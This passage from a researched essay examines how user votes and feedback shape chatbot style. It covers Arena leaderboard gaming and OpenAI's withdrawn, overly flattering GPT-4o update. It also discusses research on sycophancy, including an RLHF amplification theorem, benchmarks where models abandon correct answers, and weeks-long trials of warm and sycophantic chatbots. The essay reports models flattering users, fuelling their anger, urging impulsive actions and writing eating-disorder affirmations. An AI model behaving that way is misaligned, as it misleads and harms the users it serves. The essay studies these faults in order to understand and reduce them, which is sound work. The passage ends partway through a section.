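The episode is good evidence that a company can gain votes by tuning a model for them, and that at least one company thought this worth doing. It is weaker evidence about style, because the two versions may have differed in much besides length and emojis. In the loudness war, record labels sold the loud master to the public. Meta instead offered the vote-winning version on the Arena and gave developers a different one, so the incentive to win comparisons did not, in this case, change the model that people could download.

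Goedecke calls this long, chatty, emoji-filled style "slop" and thinks voters reward it partly because they can no longer judge the content. When he asked about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different points, and he couldn't tell which was better. But someone fixing a bug soon finds out which model helps. This fits Hsee's idea that people give little weight to what they can't evaluate, although here seeing a second answer didn't make the content easier to judge. Goedecke's evidence is mostly his own experience and the Llama 4 ranks.

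### Private trials before release

Companies can also test models on the Arena before releasing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4, and that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested extensively. A company could release the variant with the best score and keep the others' results private. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

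Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if voters have perfect taste. Each score includes some luck, and the highest of 27 is likely to include more good luck than most. In its reply, Arena estimated that this adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of comparisons. Arena said the gain of more than 100 points in the researchers' plot came from a simulation in which they had arbitrarily chosen the amount of variation.

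Suppose voters slightly overrate long answers, and a company tests 27 variants and releases the winner. It will tend to release a wordy model even if it never trains on the votes and nobody there wants longer answers. This effect matters more to the loudness-war argument than luck does, and collecting more votes reduces only the luck. Arena replied that helping companies find their best models is good. That is true to the extent that votes measure quality, and style control should help with length. But the number of variants doesn't show how they differed, so it isn't evidence that Meta was selecting for style.

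Singh and colleagues also found that companies could benefit from Arena data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The objection seems right, and since AI judges can favour formatting more than people do, some of the gain may have come from style.

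Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Since September 2025, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time and permanent publication of every score.

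### Substance against surface

The best evidence against the slop thesis comes from outside Chatbot Arena, in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. It analyses 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast by members of the public in Britain and the United States up to June 2026. Participants talked to two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them, then compared them on four qualities and chose an overall winner. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their judgments are valuable.

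Prolific found that wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60) as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. Longer answers had no advantage overall, and winners tended to be slightly more concise. Participants complained about "walls of text" but also praised thorough answers, sometimes from the same model.

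The ratio probably covers only a minority of votes. Prolific says style decided about 7% to 9% of contests, which would put clear wins for substance at around 15% to 17%. A language model scored the answers for effectiveness and other qualities, so the result depends on what that model counted as substance.

Prolific estimated how much each quality affected an answer's odds of winning, after adjusting for each model's overall strength. An answer one standard deviation more effective than its rival had 1.28 times the odds, or a 56% win rate. The same lead in verbosity slightly reduced the odds, to 0.96 times, or a 49% win rate. A more flattering answer had 1.12 times the odds, or a 53% win rate, regardless of its quality. People also slightly preferred unfounded confidence to appropriate caution.

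Under the formula for preference training at the start, a 53% win rate for flattery would be enough at β = 0.1 to raise the style's share of answers from half to 76%. Prolific warns that training on all the votes together would be worse, because the odds ratio rises to 1.33 without the adjustment for model strength. The adjusted figure is safer to use, but Prolific's explanation for the rise seems backwards. It attributes the rise to weak models that happen to flatter, yet weak models lose more often, which should make flattery look less successful.

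Prolific also found that models which reason at length before answering scored highly for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but came in the bottom half for preference. People found them careful and clinical, and preferred livelier answers. A lively explanation can be easier to follow and remember, though critics may call this preference a bias towards style.

### How much accuracy wins votes

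Fradkin and colleagues examined accuracy more closely, using Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy. A second AI judge would have put an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad group (low, middle or high). The researchers estimated how accuracy, length and a dozen other features of an answer affected votes, allowing for differences in voters' tastes.

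Voters punished serious errors. An answer that scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat an otherwise identical one that scored 3 about 73% of the time. Smaller errors mattered much less, and a perfect answer beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Judging by the range of lengths in the sample, that is about three times as long. So roughly tripling an answer's length improved its chance of winning slightly more than raising its accuracy from 7 to 10.

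This supports the claim that voters favor longer answers more than their usefulness justifies. However, errors by the AI judge make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Answers can also be equally accurate without being equally complete, so some of length's advantage may reflect useful information. Headings, lists and bold text had little effect once the researchers accounted for length, as LMSYS had also found with partly similar data.

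Prolific's opposite result on length is harder to explain. Its AI judge may have scored verbosity as padding, whereas Fradkin and colleagues counted tokens. Prolific's participants also had whole conversations with each model, so wordiness had more time to become annoying, and many of the models were newer. Neither study tested whether the longer contact is the reason, but if it is, brief comparisons overrate length, as critics suspect.

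Voters' tastes also varied widely around the average. Adding a table to an answer raised the average voter's chance of choosing it to 54%, but an estimated 42% of voters preferred answers without tables. An estimated 46% disliked emojis, and only 9% preferred shorter answers. About 16% seemed to give accuracy no weight, though this partly reflects the statistical model's assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Some of the variation may also come from the same person wanting different things on different days.

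A company that trains one model on everyone's votes could therefore give everyone tables, including the large minority who would rather not have them. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that if a router selected among ten models' answers according to each person's tastes, people would prefer the selected answer to one from the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time. The figure fell to 54% if the router used only the question. Some complaints about chatbot style may thus reflect minority tastes rather than bad choices by voters.

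### What people say they want

If people vote for qualities they say they don't care about, quick comparisons may be misleading them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using data from late 2023. The 1,396 participants first rated how important seven qualities were to them, and rated helpfulness and factual accuracy highest. They then scored up to four answers to the same prompt on a scale of 1 to 100.

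Length, which the survey had not asked about, was the feature most strongly linked to high scores. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, but these judgments had almost no relationship with the density of numbers and names, a rough measure of factual content. People may have been using length as a sign of substance, as Lambert suspects.

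But the typical answer in this data had only 57 words, and many participants had reason to want more. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, while at least 7% asked for shorter ones. Consistent with their requests, those who asked for brevity also gave length less weight in their scores, even in later conversations. The average Arena answer that Fradkin and colleagues studied had 800 tokens, so people who wanted more than 57 words in 2023 may not want even longer answers now.

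Chen and colleagues similarly found that people who said they valued one of the qualities in the survey did not give higher scores to answers with more of it, as measured from the text. They did favour models that other participants considered strong in that quality. The text measures may therefore have missed what people meant by words such as "creative" or "helpful", so the gap between what people said they valued and how they scored answers doesn't prove that they were fooled.

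### Whether rivals escalated

Meta's entry and the private trials show that companies compete for votes. Escalation would also require a style to become more pronounced from one release to the next as companies responded to each other. LMArena remarked in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which introduced a control for emotional tone, that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, but it did not measure the change.

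Prolific found no trend in flattery, with a correlation of about 0.01 between a model's order of arrival and its sycophancy. One company's flagship went from among the most sycophantic models to roughly neutral in a single generation. However, the share of contests decided by style rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more close contests that style can decide. If so, the reward for style is growing even though the models have not become more flattering.

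The evidence from these votes doesn't show that length or formatting has escalated. LMSYS estimated the effect of style at one point in time, and the average length that Fradkin and colleagues report combines answers from 2024 and 2025. The closest evidence of a trend is still the YapBench result, in which newer models were only slightly wordier and OpenAI's had become less wordy since GPT-4 Turbo.

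Companies could still have escalated without changing the rankings, because equal escalation would give none of them an advantage. They may also have copied each other's style before 2025, when Prolific's trend begins.

Still, some companies have made their models less wordy without falling in the rankings. Prolific reports that Anthropic's Claude models went from very wordy to more substantial in one generation and rose more than ten places. The newer models were presumably also more capable, so the shorter answers may not explain the rise.

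## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Prolific found no general rise in flattery, but OpenAI withdrew one version of ChatGPT within days because it was too flattering. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

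OpenAI published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising the user when that isn't warranted. According to the second account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

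### What OpenAI knew and what it inferred

OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

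The combined model did well in offline tests. OpenAI then compared it with the existing version in a live trial, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. In such trials the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the experienced staff who talk with each model before launch said that this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-release test for it. The company gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

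OpenAI could establish all of that from its own records, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In the first account, it blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, it gives an "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that the thumbs data had probably contributed to the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have tested the explanation directly.

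A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer with no alternative in view, so it is what Hsee calls a separate evaluation, not a pairwise preference. If these ratings caused the flattery, side-by-side comparison wasn't needed to produce it. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the primary reward signal. If that signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons, as is common, pairwise votes had been restraining the flattery, the opposite of what critics of those votes would expect.

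The case still supports a broader version of the first two steps, in which any quick sign of approval can mislead. Users approved of a model that OpenAI soon judged unsafe for some of them, and training on approval probably made the flattery more common. Side-by-side votes may have helped the model pass its live trial, but OpenAI gave no separate results for them. The episode doesn't show escalation, since OpenAI mentioned no rival and reversed the change within days. It is also weak evidence about the effects of long use, because the problem was obvious after a weekend.

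OpenAI promised to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when live trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give its hands-on testers more say, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Finally, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That promise is the most direct answer to the critics, but OpenAI didn't explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

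### Votes for a convincing mistake

About 18 months earlier, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had provided evidence that people's votes can reward agreement. The paper examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had judged for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the vote. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though truthfulness helped too. No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training can greatly amplify a lead of that size, as the earlier calculation showed.

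The team also compared sycophantic answers with corrections for 266 misconceptions. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the model's bias toward false answers, because the bare correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

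Five crowd workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that came with an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had little reason to feel flattered. Those who chose the wrong answer may have believed it, in which case more time and a search engine would have helped.

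Optimising for these scores had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model's feedback on a text came to depend more on whether the user claimed to like it, and the model more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers from an older model and kept the highest-scoring one, the selected answers contained fewer of these mistakes and less deference to users' wrong suggestions.

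### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what decides the direction. They begin with the earlier formula for the optimum of preference training, in which each answer's weight is exp(r/β). Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for its inverse), their theorem is

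change in the share of endorsing answers = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive if endorsing answers tend to have larger weights exp(r/β) than corrections. Z, the average weight, is always positive, so whether endorsement becomes more or less common depends only on the sign of the covariance.

Since A is either 0 or 1, the result has a simpler form. Let p be the share of endorsing answers at the start, m₁ their average weight, and m₀ the average weight of the corrections. Then

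share after training = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀),

and endorsement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is large, training is gentle and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Only the average scores then matter, and endorsement increases if endorsing answers score higher on average than corrections. This is the mean-gap condition.

Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake half the time, and every endorsement scores 1. Nine in ten of its corrections are dull and score 0, and one in ten is excellent and scores 3, so corrections average 0.3.

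| KL penalty | m₁ (endorsements) | m₀ (corrections) | Share endorsing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 55% |
| β = 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 48% |
| β = 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.24 | 15% |

Gentle training raises endorsement to 55%, as the mean gap would predict. Harder training lowers it to 15% because the few excellent corrections outweigh everything else. Conversely, if a few endorsements are unusually appealing, hard training can make a model more sycophantic even though corrections score higher on average.

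The theorem predicts that endorsement of the mistake will not increase if m₁ is no larger than m₀, for example when a reward model scores corrections higher both on average and among the very best answers. It also predicts no change if the starting model never endorses the mistake, because reweighting can't produce an answer that had zero probability. A model that is nearly certain of the facts will therefore change little unless the scores favour endorsement very strongly.

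Shapira and colleagues also showed that if the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes, the mean gap in scores equals the average log-odds of an endorsement beating a correction. This average can be negative even when endorsements win most of the votes. Suppose nine-tenths of endorsements beat any correction 60% of the time, and the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Endorsements then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would make them rarer.

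To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken hint or a challenge from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Three public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew answers from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more candidates, agreement became more common on the prompts where the scores had favoured it and rarer on the others.

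This result agrees with the theorem but tests it only weakly, since the same reward model supplied both the prediction and the selection. The endorsing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so part of the gap may reflect style. They acknowledge that commercial reward models are often much larger.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when judging answers to their own prompts, because they may share any mistaken belief in the prompt. Sharma's crowd workers judged other people's conversations, whereas ChatGPT users who give a thumbs up or down are judging replies to their own messages, as Arena voters do. The conjecture would help explain the April update, but Shapira and colleagues did not test it.

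Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. If m₁ is larger than m₀, the penalty is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀),

and otherwise it is zero. In the example at β = 2, λ is about 0.40, which brings the share of endorsements back from 55% to 50%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. Shapira and colleagues proved this but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty did reduce sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several answers.

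To use the penalty, a developer would need software that reliably detects endorsement, which is often only implied. The model could also learn during training to exploit the detector's errors. The penalty is designed only to stop sycophancy from increasing, so it would not remove any that the model already had.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy can be high even before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued back, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how far it validated users and avoided challenging them when giving personal advice. The table shows the scores after training on worked examples and then after preference training.

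| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Sycophancy in advice | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged. On average, scores rose by about a quarter of a point. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose much more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that rewards answers for passing automatic checks rather than for winning votes.

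These results don't entirely rule out human votes as a cause of the sycophancy. Commercial models already trained on preferences wrote many of the worked examples, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from votes. The three models are also far smaller than those behind popular chatbots.

Researchers had disagreed about whether sycophancy begins before or after a model learns to be an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they were measuring two different behaviours. Across five families of open models, even versions trained only to predict text leaned towards a wrong answer if the prompt attributed it to the user or a professor. But when a user objected to a correct answer without offering a reason or an alternative, those versions mostly kept it, whereas the assistants built from them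 often gave it up. In Tülu 3, this habit was strongest after training on worked examples, and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference training can evidently strengthen or weaken the habit, as the theorem allows.

### How recent models score

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it. Recent models hold out better at first, but many still give in if the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted each challenge to the tested model's last reply. They used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. The table shows the share of conversations in which the tested model gave in within 5 or 25 turns.

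| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include two to eight questions per model where the model didn't give the correct position even at the start. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, also judged all the replies, which may have biased its own score. A person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few users would argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary use. Ignorance explains only some of the failures. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns where the model gave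 in.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied less combative conversations. Their 1,500 participants made choices such as how to invest or donate, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The researchers think this was because the chatbot still supplied useful information and people allowed for its bias.

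They also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. The average model was about as sycophantic as their chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Together with Prolific's similar result, this is good evidence that companies have not been competing to flatter users more and more.

In the experiment, Conlon and Schwardmann instructed one version of the chatbot to be more sycophantic, and participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance (p < .10). This suggests that current models may already offer about as much validation as people want, in which case a company would gain nothing by adding more. But the participants were making economic decisions, and people who bring their anger or self-doubt to a chatbot, as some did with GPT-4o,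 may want more agreement.

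## Trials of chatbots over three and four weeks of use

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, so nobody found out how ChatGPT's users would have felt about it after a month. But researchers have run experiments in which some people talked for weeks with a warmer or more flattering chatbot and others with a plainer one. These trials are the most direct evidence on whether a style that appeals to users at first harms them over time.

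### Four weeks with a warm or a cold model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults agreed to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Each of the 20 conversations took five to ten minutes, and 91% of the participants who began reached the last one. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half debated British policy.

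All participants used Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers made more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmest versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

The researchers set the chatbot's warmth by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the model's internal activity as it processed the conversation. They multiplied the pattern by λ, which took five values from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. A user can undo written instructions, a simpler method, by asking the chatbot to be friendlier. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

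Steering the model to be friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The warm models in the trial probably flattered people more too, which may partly account for the results.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Once a week they also answered questions about their attachment to it. The table shows how much higher the warm models (λ above zero) scored, on average, than the cold ones (λ below zero).

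| Rating | Warm models' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Felt connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Wanted to consult it, or acted on its advice | 2.7 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |

People enjoyed the warm models more, and all of these leads are statistically significant except the one for helpfulness, which stayed near zero throughout the month.

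The warm models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth but did not reverse. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while the cold models' ratings rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people growing to like the cold models, and the rest from people tiring of the warm ones. Similarly, students in a 1950s experiment by a different Kirk came to prefer the narrow-range recordings they were given. If both trends continued in a straight line, the cold models would catch up after a little over two more weeks. But habituation often levels off, so the trial gives no reason to expect that.

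### A smaller lead, and a limit to warmth

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used to train models, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of warmth. The preference for warmth did weaken over the trial, but it didn't reverse, since people on average still found the warm model more engaging on the last day.

A preference that shrinks with use can still affect training. Suppose the warmer answer wins 55% of comparisons on the first day, a lead of 0.20 in score under the Bradley-Terry formula. If that lead shrinks by 62%, as the lead in engagingness did, it falls to about 0.08 and the warmer answer wins 52%. With β = 0.1 and a model that was warm half the time at the start, training on first-day votes would make it warm 88% of the time, and training on last-day votes about 68%. Using the last-day votes would therefore roughly halve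 the increase. This is only an illustration, since a rating out of 100 does not convert neatly into a vote between two answers.

Participants in the trial never saw two models together, so side-by-side comparison did not produce the early lead. A short period of use was enough to produce it, and the same may be true of the thumbs-up clicks behind OpenAI's update.

People liked moderate warmth best. Engagement and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at the warmest setting. Making a chatbot warmer than this would make it less appealing, so a race between companies to add warmth should eventually stop by itself. Similarly, many of Croghan's listeners had a favourite amount of limiting and disliked any more than that.

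Chatbot makers may not have reached that point yet. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking on a scale of 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model of 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at λ = 0.28, which is below the best-liked setting.

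This trend is stronger evidence than the Chatbot Arena votes that a style has grown across the industry. It doesn't conflict with the finding by Prolific and by Conlon and Schwardmann that flattery has not increased, because a model can be friendly without agreeing with everything. But the trend doesn't show that companies were copying each other. Each may have found separately that people like a moderately warm chatbot, as the trial confirms. The prompts were also written to test the steering, so they probably invited warmth more often than everyday requests do.

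### Attachment, mood and wellbeing

Participants became more attached to their chatbots while the warm models lost some of their appeal. Each week they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about two points a week in all groups, and somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same weeks participants felt less understood, and that decline was also faster with warmer models.

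Kirk and colleagues compare this with a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness at parting had risen or fallen over the month. For 23%, liking fell and sadness rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. Assigning people to a warm model instead of a cold one added about one person in every 23 to this group.

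That evidence is thin because the sorting counts any rise or fall, however small, and most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Slight sadness after a month of daily conversations is not much of a symptom. About 59% of participants came to like their chatbot more, made up of 45% whose sadness also rose and 14% whose sadness fell. This fits poorly with the idea that the appeal of chatbots generally wears off.

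The researchers also tried to measure attachment by what people did. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye, which 44% did. The rate was highest with moderately warm models, but it was also high with the coldest one, and the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. Fewer did so in a separate trial with only one chatbot session, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random.

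Warmth made no detectable difference to wellbeing. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Intervals this narrow make a sizeable average harm or benefit within four weeks very unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this effect faded over the month.

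The topic of conversation mattered a little more. Participants who discussed their emotions every day ended up 0.06 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those who debated policy. The researchers assigned topics at random, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny and unrelated to the chatbot's manner.

### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

A trial of sycophancy gave a different result. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to one of three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The sycophantic version affirmed the user's views and reasoning, the neutral one took no side, and the challenging one raised counterarguments. All three used GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and formatting. Because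 GPT-4o tends to affirm people, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

Throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than those with the neutral one, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. The feeling of being understood increased over time, and faster with the sycophantic chatbot, although none of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. In the British trial, that feeling had declined. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the two trials used different models and questions, and half of the British participants were talking about policy.

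The helpfulness ratings also differ from those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where people making economic decisions found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful. People seem to want a chatbot to agree with them more about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment.

Participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

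Ibrahim and colleagues had planned this measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on three of the four main outcomes, which were how well understood participants felt by other people, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how likely they were to rate themselves above average. The fourth outcome was the preference for taking personal problems to friends and family. All groups had this preference, but it was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group. As in the British trial, general wellbeing did not differ.

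The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the flattering chatbot raising the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, this gap was 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, but this kind of analysis can't establish whether it came before the lower satisfaction.

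A shorter experiment with 592 people gives the explanation some support. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The researchers also considered whether flattery had turned people against those they had quarrelled with. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more.

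Flattery probably does less harm in ordinary use than it did in the trial. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do damage. Few people bring a chatbot such a problem four times a week. On the other hand, commercial chatbots often remember past conversations, and some people have used them for years.

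To find out which style people would choose, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 other people try all three chatbots, unlabeled and in random order, for three exchanges each. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

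So a style that won a quick comparison also had a measurable downside over three weeks, which is close to what the critics predict. However, the downside was measured in a different group from the people who made the choice, and 45% of those who chose picked a chatbot that didn't flatter them. The researchers also produced the flattery with instructions, not preference training.

### Tiring of a style, or liking it at a cost

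The two trials suggest that a style can "wear badly" in two ways. People may tire of it, as participants partly did with the warm models, or they may keep liking it while it harms them in some other way, as apparently happened with the sycophantic chatbot.

The loudness analogy applies only to people growing tired of something. Engineers complain that a heavily limited album becomes unpleasant to hear, so the supposed harm is in the listening itself. People buy records mainly to enjoy them, and someone who still enjoys an album after a month has lost little from its loudness. Even Kirk's students, who learned to like poor sound, arguably lost nothing they cared about. The main exception would be hearing damage, which the guinea pig experiment suggests is possible but doesn't establish in people.

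By contrast, much of the value of a chatbot's answer depends on what happens after the conversation. Someone may ask whether to resign, how to treat a rash or who was at fault in an argument. A pleasant answer can leave the user worse off, and the user is less likely to notice the harm because they enjoyed the answer.

If people get tired of a chatbot's manner, some of them will switch to a plainer one, and the company will have a reason to change. A record label that made its albums exhausting would risk losing sales in the same way. But if people continue to like a manner that harms them, the company will keep its customers.

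Asking people after a month how much they like a chatbot would show whether they had tired of it. The sycophantic chatbot would have scored well on that question, and researchers found its harm only by asking about participants' friends.

### Second thoughts about an answer

Using an answer may also change people's minds about it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice, first just after it ends and again when they open a related email, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about travel. The researchers assume that the user may have acted on the answer by then.

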